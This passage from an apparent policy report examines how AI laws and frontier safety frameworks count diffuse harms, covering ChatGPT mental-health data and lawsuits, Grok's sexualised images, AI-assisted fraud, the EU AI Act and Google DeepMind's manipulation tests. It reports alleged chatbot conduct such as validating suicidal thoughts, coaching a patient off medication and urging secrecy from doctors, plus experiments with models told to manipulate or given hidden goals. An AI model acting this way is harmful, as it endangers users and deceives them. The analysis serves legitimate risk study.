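| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't be added together.

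OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, consulted clinicians about them, and looked for matches in real traffic. It called the results an initial analysis that might change materially. The main difficulty is that these conversations are rare, so even a small error rate among ordinary users produces many false alarms. If 150 of 100,000 users were planning suicide, a detector that found 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 100 wrongly. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases, but its post doesn't give the error rates. The system also can't find people who never mention their plans to ChatGPT.

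The estimates describe the state users were in, which may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. They don't show whether a conversation harmed someone, helped them or had no effect. They also don't approximate a count of deaths. At the world suicide rate, about 1,400 of 800 million people would die by suicide in an average week. Even if OpenAI had flagged all of them, more than 800 flagged users would have survived the week for each one who died.

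OpenAI deals with these risks mainly through product testing. It already tested new models on suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it added other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to the standard tests for future releases. In OpenAI's automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. On conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the score rose from 27 to 92 per cent. Clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers on suicide and self-harm from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

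These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI and measure the model's answers, not how those answers affect users. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI's post gives no minimum score for releasing a model.

OpenAI had started changing ChatGPT before it published the estimates. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) described a 120-day plan, announced that September, to send conversations showing acute distress to models that follow safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI also planned to make it easier to reach emergency services and to let users name a trusted contact.

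None of this depended on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says in the footnote defining severe harm that its wider safety work covers many risks "with harms below this severity". Suicide and psychosis would probably not meet the framework's criteria, for the same reasons as the deaths from bad medical advice.

The state laws exclude most of these cases because of the type of conduct involved. Encouraging someone to die by suicide is a crime in California, but it is normally a separate offence from murder and assault, and SB 53's list of conduct doesn't include it. Separate deaths after separate conversations would also be hard to count as a single incident.

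### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts don't require a minimum number of deaths, so they can hear cases that the frameworks leave out. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports their claim that ChatGPT validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his misuse of the product. Four more wrongful-death suits followed that November. Other cases concern violence against third parties, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut and a mass shooting at Florida State University.

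There are now dozens of private suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents people suing technology companies, filed three more in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. In the other two, the plaintiffs blame months of manipulation by ChatGPT for their psychosis. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists product liability, negligence and deliberate encouragement of suicide among the claims.

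One case closely resembles the hypothetical example of bad medical advice. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer, allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to stop taking her epilepsy medicine and urged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February 2026, and a medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. The family's lawyers note that OpenAI's Model Spec forbids users to override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. They argue that the company knew how to set a firm limit and should have done so here. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it had since discontinued the model.

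Governments have sued OpenAI too. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) recounts that Florida was the first, in June 2026, and British Columbia followed in September. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, which would break consumer protection law, and of creating a public nuisance. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI points to its parental controls and the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August.

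The states' complaints also cover a danger that the frameworks do address. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* describes allegations that OpenAI let rogue models, which one complaint calls "cyberhacking agents", hack other companies. Consumer protection law can therefore apply to both a conversation with one teenager and an autonomous cyberattack, because the test is whether a company misled the public, with no minimum amount of harm.

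The allegations are unproven, and no verdict in any of these cases appears to be public. Even a series of verdicts would be little help in estimating the total, because a family can sue only if it finds the conversations, suspects that they mattered and can get a lawyer. Someone whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a crisis line has no reason to sue, so the lawsuits contain almost no evidence of benefit. But lawsuits allow a close examination of the messages that preceded a death, which national statistics don't.

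### What a 2 per cent change would look like

WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide that year. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) reports a rate of 8.9 per 100,000, adjusted for age differences between national populations. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* separately estimates a rate of 9.0 per 100,000, with a likely range of 8.3 to 9.6.

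Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, half as many again as ChatGPT had in October 2025, and that they die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year. If *N* is the number of users and *r* is the rate, the expected number of suicides is

*N* × *r* = 1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year.

About 108,000 users would therefore die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 2 per cent, there would be 2,160 more or fewer deaths a year.

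The 2 per cent figure is arbitrary. The calculation shows how large an effect could go unnoticed in a total. It doesn't estimate ChatGPT's effect, which could be larger or smaller, and in either direction. The rate among users also probably differs from the world rate, since their ages and countries differ from those of the world population.

An increase of 2,160 deaths would be more than 40 times the states' casualty figure, and would meet OpenAI's figure of "thousands" if that means 2,000 or more. Yet it would mean fewer than two extra deaths a year for every million users. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests that there may be more than 20 suicide attempts for each adult who dies by suicide, so the same 2 per cent increase could mean more than 40,000 attempts.

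A change of this size would be very hard to detect in the total. The expected number of suicides among users would be 99,600 at a rate of 8.3 per 100,000 and 115,200 at a rate of 9.6. The gap between those figures is seven times the size of the effect. Chance variation, at a few hundred deaths, is a smaller problem.

A randomised trial would avoid the uncertainty about the baseline, but it would need too many people to be practical. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2 per cent difference, researchers would need about 40,000 suicides in each group. They would have to spend a year following roughly 440 million people who use the chatbot and another 440 million who don't. If they counted attempts instead, assuming attempts are 20 times as common, they would still need more than 20 million people in each group.

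Researchers therefore study outcomes that change more often, such as symptoms, and have found some evidence of benefit. Heinz and colleagues, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), randomly assigned 210 adults to a therapy chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had fallen more in the chatbot group. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 3 per cent credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts.

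Neither result transfers easily to ChatGPT. Clinicians designed Therabot for treatment and supervised its use, while the Replika survey relied on users' own accounts and had no comparison group. Some evidence also points the other way. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more were lonelier at the end. Heavy use could make people lonely, or lonely people could use chatbots more.

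The benefits and harms could also fall on different people. If a chatbot prevented 5,000 suicides and contributed to 5,000 others, the annual national total would not change, even though thousands of families might have good reason to sue.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok posts publicly on X, a social network owned by xAI. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed or in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in their New York Times report, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

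To estimate how many were sexualised, the reporters used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample and classified it with the help of AI, according to heise online's *Analyses*. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined a separate set. The highest share, reported by TechSpot, came from an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, which covered 24 hours according to Futurism.

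| Analysis | Images examined | What the analysts counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 posted from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| CCDH | 20,000 posted from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Genevieve Oh | One day's images | Sexualised images | 85% |

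Much of the disagreement probably arises because the analysts counted different things. In the AI Forensics set, 81 per cent of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, which works out at about 43 per cent of all the images, close to the newspaper's result. CCDH's broad definition included swimwear and underwear as well as sexual positions.

Multiplying each share by the number of images posted in its period gives 1.8 million sexualised images of women for the newspaper and about 3 million sexualised images of people of any age for CCDH. With a sample of 20,000, the random sampling error in CCDH's total is only about 30,000 either way, so mistakes by the AI classifier matter far more.

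The estimate for children is less certain. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH found 101 sexualised images that probably showed children and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With only 101 images, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Using a classifier to estimate age from a picture adds further error.

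All of these figures count images rather than victims, and one woman could appear in hundreds of them. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, or establish whether anyone had consented, so some of the 3 million may be harmless. But the counts also leave out images people made privately on Grok's own app and website.

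The states' definition excludes this episode because of the kind of harm. An image that humiliates someone doesn't kill them or damage their property, and it would be hard to argue that the distress is a serious injury. The laws don't put a monetary value on that distress. If they did, $334 per image would bring CCDH's total above $1 billion. The conduct isn't on the list either, because a person asked for each image and making a sexualised picture isn't one of the listed crimes. If a criminal used the picture for blackmail, the criminal rather than the AI would be committing extortion.

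Governments responded within days, using laws unrelated to frontier models. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reported that governments around the world were already pushing back by 6 January. Zeale's *Global backlash mounts over Musk's Grok AI* lists the first steps. The European Commission announced an investigation, French ministers reported X to prosecutors, and India formally demanded that the company remove obscene material. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X and xAI about their duties under the Online Safety Act. Authorities in Malaysia and the United States also began investigations.

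A single image is enough to break the laws against child sexual abuse material, so officials did not have to wait for a count of the images before acting. The law protects adults less well. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes, but it covers only nudity and sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures would probably fall outside it.

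X limited image generation on its platform to paying users on 8 or 9 January and blocked more kinds of request on 14 January, according to The Independent. Reporters at The New York Times found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website kept making sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January. The restrictions came quickly, though only after millions of images had been made, and they did not depend on a framework threshold.

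### AI-assisted fraud

Fraud is the easiest of the three harms to compare with the figures in the laws, because its losses are already measured in dollars. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people in the United States report online crime. The center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Of those complaints, 22,364 were AI-related, with losses of $893 million, about 89 per cent of the $1 billion figure in the California and New York laws.

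| Type of AI-related complaint | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Business email compromise (for example, impersonating an executive to redirect a payment) | 135 | $30 million |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19 million |
| Romance scams and fake family emergencies | 626 | $19 million |
| All other types | 16,673 | $192 million |

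The last row is roughly what remains of the total. The FBI's breakdown assigns fewer than half of those complaints to a named type of crime, so the rest are hard to interpret.

"AI-related" means only that the complaint refers to artificial intelligence. The count would therefore include someone who lost money to a fake fund that advertised an AI trading system, even if the criminals never used AI, and miss someone deceived by a chatbot they thought was a person. The FBI believes the count is far too low for investment fraud, where total losses were over $8 billion, because many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. People may also file twice or not at all, and the FBI can revise the amounts as investigations proceed.

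True losses from AI-assisted fraud in the United States could easily exceed $1 billion a year, since AI would only have to play a part in about 5 per cent of all losses reported to the FBI. If the AI-related losses grow by 26 per cent in 2026, as total losses did in 2025, they will reach about $1.1 billion. Passing $1 billion would not create a duty under either law, because the losses would come from thousands of unrelated crimes.

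The single-incident clause is therefore the first obstacle. The average AI-related loss was about $40,000, so a single incident would need about 25,000 victims with average losses to exceed $1 billion. It is uncertain whether a court would treat even one long fraud campaign as a single incident, and these complaints come from many campaigns. By contrast, the theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, which the FBI blamed on North Korea, would have exceeded the statutory figure by itself. It was also larger than all the AI-related losses reported in the year.

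Human involvement is the second obstacle. The FBI describes criminals who use AI to write thousands of varied messages, clone a relative's voice or put a celebrity's face on a false endorsement. Large criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run many of the cryptocurrency investment scams, often using trafficked people as forced labour. Fraud run by people falls outside the definition, however much money it takes. Fully automated scams would remove this obstacle but not the first.

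The complaints also don't identify which AI models were used. A criminal might use a frontier chatbot for the script, a small voice-cloning program for the call and an older image generator for the photographs. The laws apply only to frontier models, and the FBI's figures don't show how much of the $893 million involved one.

Criminal law mostly deals with the people who commit fraud. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announced charges against two Chinese nationals, the seizure of 503 scam websites and court restraints on $700 million in cryptocurrency. The FBI also contacts victims of ongoing investment scams, and credits this programme with preventing more than $500 million in potential losses since 2024. These efforts can recover money or stop a particular gang, but they don't require AI developers to do anything.

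Developers control fraud mainly through usage policies that forbid it and staff who enforce those policies by closing accounts. Meta's framework also covers large-scale scams, but it doesn't specify how high total reported losses must be before the company has to act.

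## Rules that count harm by its reach or its total

Some AI rules consider how many people a model reaches, start from a single death, or add up harm over a year, instead of measuring harm one event at a time. Two hypothetical risks help show which of these rules would count many small incidents. The first is a rare disaster, in which a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a single event that kills 10,000 people. The second is scattered deaths, in which a model causes 1,000 separate incidents a year that each kill one person.

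A severity threshold covers only the rare disaster, whose 10,000 deaths are 200 times California's and New York's casualty figure and well within OpenAI's "thousands". None of the scattered incidents comes close to either threshold.

### Expected deaths and frequency–fatality curves

Expected harm, the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability, gives the opposite ranking. The rare disaster comes to 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 expected deaths a year. The scattered deaths come to 1,000, 100 times as many.

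This sum includes incidents of any size, but it doesn't show how the deaths are grouped. Ten separate deaths a year would come to 10, the same as the rare disaster. The result also depends heavily on the probability. If the true chance of the disaster were 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000, it would also come to 1,000 expected deaths, and estimates for new kinds of AI accident could easily be wrong by that factor of 100.

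Safety engineers in the chemical and nuclear industries use frequency–fatality curves to keep track of how deaths are grouped into events. For each number of deaths *N*, the curve shows *F*(*N*), the expected number of events a year that kill *N* or more people. The last column below shows a limit based on a British criterion.

| Deaths in one event | Rare disaster, events a year | Scattered deaths, events a year | Limit of 0.01 ÷ *N* |
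|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 50 or more | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 or more | 0.001 | 0 | 0.000001 |

The rare disaster is a long, flat line close to the bottom of the graph. The scattered deaths are a single very high point at the left. Expected deaths are the sum of all the values on the curve:

*F*(1) + *F*(2) + *F*(3) + …

This works because an event that kills three people appears in *F*(1), *F*(2) and *F*(3), so it counts three times. The sum for the rare disaster has 10,000 terms of 0.001, which add up to 10. The sum for the scattered deaths has one term of 1,000. Many different curves can have the same sum, so expected deaths alone cannot distinguish one large event from many small ones.

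The British criterion comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. HSE proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based the figure on the risks from a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and meant it for a single major industrial site. The number of deaths is almost the same as in the two state laws, but HSE also specified a frequency.

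The rare disaster fails this test because its frequency of 1 in 1,000 is five times the limit. The scattered deaths pass because no single incident kills 50 people. HSE set only one point, but analysts often draw a line through it by requiring an event ten times as deadly to be ten times as rare. On that line, the rare disaster, which kills 10,000 people, has a frequency 1,000 times the limit.

If analysts extended the line down to one death, the scattered deaths would be 100,000 times over the limit. So the curve can cover small incidents, and it leaves them out only when the limit starts at a higher number of deaths. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites, for example, starts at ten. Starting higher is sensible, mainly because regulators use such limits for disasters and have other rules for ordinary accidents.

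HSE has such rules. It suggests that an industrial hazard should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year, and it regards a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If the scattered deaths were spread evenly across 100 million users, each user's chance would be 1 in 100,000, which is between the two limits. Under British law, a company is expected to keep reducing a risk in that range unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

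The total matters in that comparison. At the US Department of Transportation's $13.7 million per life, preventing the scattered deaths would be worth $13.7 billion a year, while removing the risk of the rare disaster would be worth $137 million a year. A regulator that applied HSE's whole approach to AI would therefore have a reason to act on both risks, though under different rules.

### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

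The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". In either case, the effects must be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that use the model.

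Reach can therefore be enough to make an impact significant. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, adds that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but doesn't require multiplying the two. It also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so 1,000 deaths in 1,000 places can count together.

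The harder condition for the scattered deaths to meet is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The link is obvious if a model helps somebody build a weapon that weaker models could not help build. Bad medical advice is harder to link to these capabilities, since a weaker model would probably give more of it. A regulator could argue that the danger does come from an advanced model's capabilities, because people follow its advice only when they expect it to be right, and it usually is. That argument is plausible, but the definition doesn't settle whether it is correct.

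### How the Code of Practice selects risks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out in detail how a developer can comply. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published the final version in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part for models with systemic risk.

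Under the chapter, a developer always has to assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists in its guide:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
2. Loss of control of a model.
3. Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
4. Harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

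The rare disaster would probably fall under one of the first three. The scattered deaths could fall under manipulation if somebody used a model to talk many people into dangerous choices, but deaths from honest mistakes would not.

The developer also has to look for other systemic risks, starting with a list of candidates under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to draw on the Code's examples, which include public mental health, privacy, economic security, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Two of the three widespread harms with large counts are therefore close to these examples: distress among ChatGPT users and Grok's sexualised images. The examples don't include fraud by name, although economic security might cover it.

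The developer also uses information from post-release monitoring, serious incidents and near misses to make the list. It then examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the Act's definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale. Six others contribute to the judgement, and the table applies them to the two invented risks.

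| Contributing characteristic | Rare disaster | Scattered deaths from bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capabilities | Probably | Doubtful |
| Grows with the model's reach | Perhaps | Yes |
| Can happen faster than safeguards can respond | Probably | Probably not |
| Can set off other systemic risks | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Is hard or impossible to reverse | Yes | Yes, for each death |
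| A few people or events can do disproportionate damage | Yes | No |

These six characteristics inform the decision, but a risk doesn't need to have all of them. One is that the risk grows with the model's reach, which is a clear reason to include the scattered deaths. The Code's examples of sources of risk also support including them. These examples include a tendency to invent information, unreliable performance and the number of end users, all of which can be present in a model that has no unusual ability to cause harm.

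The experts who chaired the drafting seem to have intended a narrower scope. In a statement published with the chapter, they asked the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. They also assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. Their statement is not part of the law, but a developer that did not treat bad medical advice as a systemic risk could cite it. The developer initially decides which other risks are systemic, and under the current text it could defend either including bad medical advice or leaving it out.

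Once a developer identifies a risk, it must write scenarios for it, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding, and may need to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under these rules, unlike the American reporting rules, a widespread harm can lead to restrictions on a model.

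The Code lets developers set the limits. For the four required risks, a developer defines tiers based mainly on capabilities. For any other risk, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Those might better suit a problem like bad advice, where the harm depends on the error rate and the number of users. One of the Code's examples of an estimate pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. The Code doesn't specify whether a developer using that approach should enter the scattered deaths as single deaths, which would make them look minor, or as a near-certain 1,000 deaths a year, which would make them look very serious.

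A developer must judge whether each identified risk is acceptable, and also whether the "overall systemic risk" is. The overall judgment could catch moderate risks that are serious together. It wouldn't catch a harm that the developer never identified as systemic, and the Code has no formula for adding the risks up.

### Serious incidents, which can involve one death

The Act's rule on serious incidents covers much smaller harms. The European Commission page defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An AI system here means a product such as a chatbot, not the model inside it.

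The Code's deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

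The developer sends the report to the AI Office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where relevant. It sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the resolution.

This reporting rule treats the two invented risks in the opposite way. The rare disaster would produce no serious incident in 999 years out of 1,000, though a near miss could give a warning. The scattered deaths would produce 1,000 reportable incidents a year. Developers may combine similar incidents from the same reporting period into one report. If the deaths were spread evenly, about 27 would occur in each ten-day period, so roughly 37 initial reports could cover the year and still put the deaths on record.

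That result assumes that the developer knows its model was involved. The developer must report an incident if it establishes a causal link or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". In the earlier example of bad medical advice, a developer that investigated each death separately might not suspect its model in any of the 5,000 deaths the model caused, and so might report none. The rule can therefore cover many small incidents when someone can trace each one, as families have tried to do in the lawsuits against OpenAI, but it may miss an increase in harm that appears only in statistics.

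The Code partly allows for this by requiring a report to include any patterns from monitoring that seem connected to the incident, such as combined data on near misses. But someone still has to identify a first incident that the pattern can be connected to.

Incident reports can also lead to changes in a developer's framework. The developer must consider serious incidents when it assesses risk. If incidents or near misses suggest that a model's systemic risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must review whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework. The Code does not set a number of incidents that triggers this review.

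### What signatories have assessed

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which signed the whole Code. xAI, the company behind Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, which lists non-consensual intimate images among its examples of possible systemic risks. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

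There is no public sign that any developer has used the Code to assess scattered harms other than manipulation. Under the Code, a framework must contain acceptance criteria for each systemic risk the developer identifies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the four required risks. Google DeepMind's framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and a combined category for AI research and misalignment (models acting against what people intend). Neither has a category for public mental health or bad medical advice, which suggests that neither company has classified these as systemic risks. This isn't conclusive, because the full reports developers send to the AI Office are confidential and may cover more than the published documents.

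No serious incident report about a diffuse harm appears to be public either, and the same confidentiality rules would apply to such a report. The Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok's images, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act until August 2026, so there has been little time for a test case.

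### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Manipulation is the best-documented case of a developer testing for a harm that can consist of many small effects. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for it in September 2025. The current wording is in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), dated 17 April, the latest version the company lists.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if its conversations with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes areas the company has identified. The changes must also reasonably lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale", where "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

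The phrase "expected harm at severe scale" could mean two things. If "severe" describes the expected total, the scattered deaths are far more likely to qualify than the rare disaster, because their expected total is 1,000 deaths a year and the disaster's is 10. If "severe" describes the size of each event, and "expected" only means that its probability is also considered, the rare disaster qualifies and the scattered deaths don't. The framework gives no figure for "severe" that would help readers choose between these meanings.

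The second reading fits the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, which use the same phrase and concern large attacks. The first fits manipulation better, since a model that changes beliefs one conversation at a time would rarely cause a disaster in a single event. Google DeepMind also accepts that harm from manipulation may be slow. It argues against costly security measures to prevent theft of such a model, citing the "lower velocity" of these scenarios and society's ability to defend itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, normally treats slow harm as a reason to leave a risk out.

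The threshold covers people who misuse a model to manipulate others, so it leaves out accidental bad advice. Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier for harm that is "significant but not severe", which covers weapons and the combined category for AI research and misalignment, but not manipulation. Google DeepMind may extend the tier to other risks later.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested one model against the threshold. The company recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and could use manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Researchers recorded each person's opinion before and after, and whether the person would sign a petition or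 donate to a related cause.

They compared the groups using odds ratios. Suppose that 30 of 100 people change their minds after reading the cards and 40 of 100 do so after talking with the chatbot. The odds are 30 to 70 in the first group and 40 to 60 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that people changed their minds equally often in both groups.

Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative techniques more often than the older model but was not measurably more effective. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, or come near the earlier level at which the company would look more closely. The report doesn't give that level as a number.

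Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) later reported a larger project in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Its nine studies covered public policy, investment and dietary supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. One group used a version of the model instructed to use manipulative techniques. A second used a version that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. A third used only information cards.

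On public policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's messages contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was not. Both versions persuaded people more than the cards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. Counting manipulative messages is therefore not enough to measure manipulation. The results also varied by topic and country. The model had least success on health, according to the company's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). In one comparison on supplements, the version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preference.

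One reason Akbulut and colleagues give for studying small effects is that a low level of harm to each individual may add up to large-scale harm to society. Their experiments couldn't ethically cause serious harm, so they used small stakes as a proxy, such as a $3 bonus that participants could give away.

Getting from these results to expected harm would take two more numbers. If *U* is the number of people a manipulative model reaches, *d* is the extra share whose behaviour it changes, and *h* is the average harm to each of them, then

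expected harm = *U* × *d* × *h*.

With 10 million people (*U*), an extra 1 per cent who change their behaviour (*d*) and a 1-in-100 chance of death for each of those (*h*), the result is 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1,000 deaths, the same as in the scattered case. The experiments provide evidence about *d* under laboratory conditions but little about *h*, and *U* depends on how people use the model after release. Google DeepMind considers the scale of a release when it decides whether a model's safeguards are adequate, but the published test results are far from enough to calculate total harm.

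### Crisis referrals under California's SB 243

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, requires a yearly count, but it applies to a different group of companies from SB 53. It covers operators of companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Bots that only provide customer service are excluded. Whether the law covers a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT is open to argument.

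Operators must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports cannot identify users, and the office must publish data from them.

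The law sets no minimum, so it can cover harm that adds up across separate conversations. But it counts referrals, which are responses to distress rather than injuries. The count could rise because more users are in danger, because the chatbot has more users, or because the operator has become better at noticing distress. A company that missed most people in crisis would report a misleadingly low number.

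The referral count would not reveal either of the two hypothetical risks. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates imply that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If each received one referral a week, the worldwide total would exceed 62 million a year, and nobody could detect 1,000 deaths in that total. The data would be more useful if operators also reported how many users they have and how often their systems miss someone in crisis. The law imposes no further duty at any number of referrals, though people injured by a violation can sue.

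### Proposals for numerical limits

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended that companies define how much AI risk is too much, in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm, and use these risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Like the Frontier Model Forum, they thought companies should base most decisions on capability thresholds until estimates of AI risk improve. They thought regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

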